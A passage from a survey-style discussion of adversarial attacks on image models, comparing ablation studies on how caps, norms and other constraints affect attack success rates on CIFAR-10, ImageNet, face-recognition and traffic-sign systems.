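Here $D$ is the number of pixel values, $b$ is the average budget, and $M_i$ is the importance of a pixel, computed once from the gradient at the original image and scaled to average 1. (In practice they smooth the absolute value slightly.) The term rewards changes at pixels of above-average importance and penalises changes elsewhere. It leaves the feasible set as it is. Their ablations therefore show the effect of the search and the effect of the cap side by side, as success rates (%) on 1,000 CIFAR-10 and 500 ImageNet images:

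| Search | Cap | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | yes | 10.2 | 24.0 |
| Steering by a random map | yes | 14.2 | 29.2 |
| Steering by importance | yes | 19.6 | 36.8 |
| Steering by importance | no | 18.3 | 40.4 |

Dropping the cap raised success by 3.6 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 1.3 on CIFAR-10, although, again, an ideal attacker could not do worse with a constraint removed. Steering by importance raised success by 9.4 and 12.8 points with every constraint unchanged. Even steering by a map with no information about the model helped more than dropping the cap. Replacing the sequence of projections with the exact joint projection changed success by at most 0.4 points.

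It would be wrong to conclude that the cap is cheap. Shirian and Vadaei also ran $\ell_1$-APGD on some of the same models, and on their largest CIFAR-10 model the results were as follows:

| Attack | Total $\ell_1$ budget | Cap | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered by importance | 48 | none | 18.0 |
| Steered by importance | 48 | about 12/255 | 18.0 |
| $\ell_1$-APGD | 12 | none | 84.0 |
| $\ell_1$-APGD | 48 | about 12/255 | 32.6 |

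They warn against treating the difference between the last two rows as the effect of the cap, because the budgets differ too. Still, a perturbation of total size 12 also fits a budget of 48, so at least 84% of these images have adversarial examples within the larger budget when there is no cap. The steered attack found them for 18%. It moves every pixel by the same amount in each step, which spreads the change widely even without a cap, so removing the cap hardly affects it. For an attacker who can concentrate the change, the cap probably lowers the success rate on this model by around 50 points, unless $\ell_1$-APGD missed many solutions under the cap.

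The same argument fails on ImageNet. $\ell_1$-APGD succeeded more often with the cap (69.0%) than without it (44.5%), but the capped runs had a budget of about 2,360 and the uncapped runs had a budget of 60. The larger budget could easily outweigh any reduction in success caused by the cap.

Other work also suggests that results depend on the optimiser. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) tests methods that avoid projection. At each step, they find the best perturbation for the linearised loss, as in the example with four pixels, and move part of the way towards it. Advanced variants did substantially better than the basic method, especially under $\ell_1$ limits. In an ablation with the basic method, a weakness of the optimiser could therefore be mistaken for an effect of the constraint.

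### Other limits on images

Several recent studies of image attacks each removed or loosened one limit on colour, shape, smoothness, visibility or the number of changed pixels. Most of them examined attacks other than white-box attacks on classifiers.

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) designs a printed patch using one face-recognition model to fool others. By default the patch is grey and symmetric. *Beauty and the Beast* (2026) protects face photographs against face swapping and uses an editing loss to make the change less visible. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) generates deceptive traffic signs. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) uses a smoothness loss in an attack that has to work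 from different viewpoints. *GreedyPixel* (2025) attacks a model pixel by pixel by querying it, without access to its weights.

| Constraint | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric face patch | dropped | success fell from 80.7% to 65.4% |
| Grey face patch | full colour allowed | success fell from 80.7% to 70.1% |
| Editing loss, face swapping | dropped | protection score rose from 0.240 to 0.267, LPIPS from 0.059 to 0.072 |
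| Similarity loss, traffic signs | dropped | success barely changed, but many signs no longer qualified |
| Smoothness loss, physical attack | dropped | the attack became weaker |
| Number of changed pixels | query limit raised | success rose |

In the first two rows, a larger feasible set again gave a lower success rate. The explanation may differ from the one for the transformer, because this attack has to work on models other than the one it was optimised against. A full-colour patch can raise the loss further on that model and still work less well on others. The rule that a larger set cannot hurt applies only to the loss that the attack maximises. A constraint can help transfer because it keeps the patch from relying on details of one model. The physical attack may benefit similarly. Its developers attribute the effect of the smoothness loss partly to the fact that fine noise becomes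 less effective when the viewpoint changes.

An ablation that drops a term from the loss but keeps the rule behind it doesn't measure how much the rule hinders the attack, as the row on traffic signs shows. Without the similarity loss, the signs often contained readable text such as "STOP", which disqualified them as attacks, but the success rate did not account for this. Counting only valid signs would show a larger effect, but it would measure how much the attack needs the loss term.

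*GreedyPixel* needs about eight queries for each pixel it changes, so a limit of 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10 lets it change at most 625 of 1,024 pixels. Raising the query limit in the last row therefore allows both a less sparse perturbation and a longer search, and the two effects aren't separated. GRASP's ablation has a similar weakness because it introduced projection and new weights at the same time.

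The editing loss is the only case in the table where the trade-off looks as expected. Dropping it made the protection about 11% stronger by its own score and the LPIPS distance 22% larger. The two percentages are on different scales, so whether the stronger protection is worth the visible change depends on how much the owner of the photograph minds that change.

### Equal budgets or equal success

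Most studies fix the budget and compare success rates. In *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this comparison is misleading when appearance matters. At the same $\ell_\infty$ budget, attacks that transfer better also produce worse-looking images. But when Dai and colleagues varied the budget to compare attacks at equal success rates, the stronger attacks scored better on almost all of their visual metrics because they needed a smaller budget.

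They then added a penalty on the largest change to any value, inside the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255. Averaged over the attacks they modified, LPIPS fell by 17% while the success rate stayed the same or improved. This fits the finding that ordinary models leave the attacker many ways to spread a perturbation out. But the two results don't measure the same effect on the attacker, because a penalty discourages large changes without forbidding them, and the success rate here is an average over seven unseen models and the one the attacker used.

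Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, studied how the choice of norm shapes the perturbation. They ran white-box attacks under p-norms from $\ell_1$ to $\ell_2$ and set each budget so that the model's accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. They found the best balance between sparse and smooth changes at values of $p$ between 1.3 and 1.5. Making every attack equally successful suits their question, but it means the experiment cannot show which norm restricts the attacker most.

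The cost would then have to show up in the budgets, but a budget under one norm has no fixed equivalent under another.
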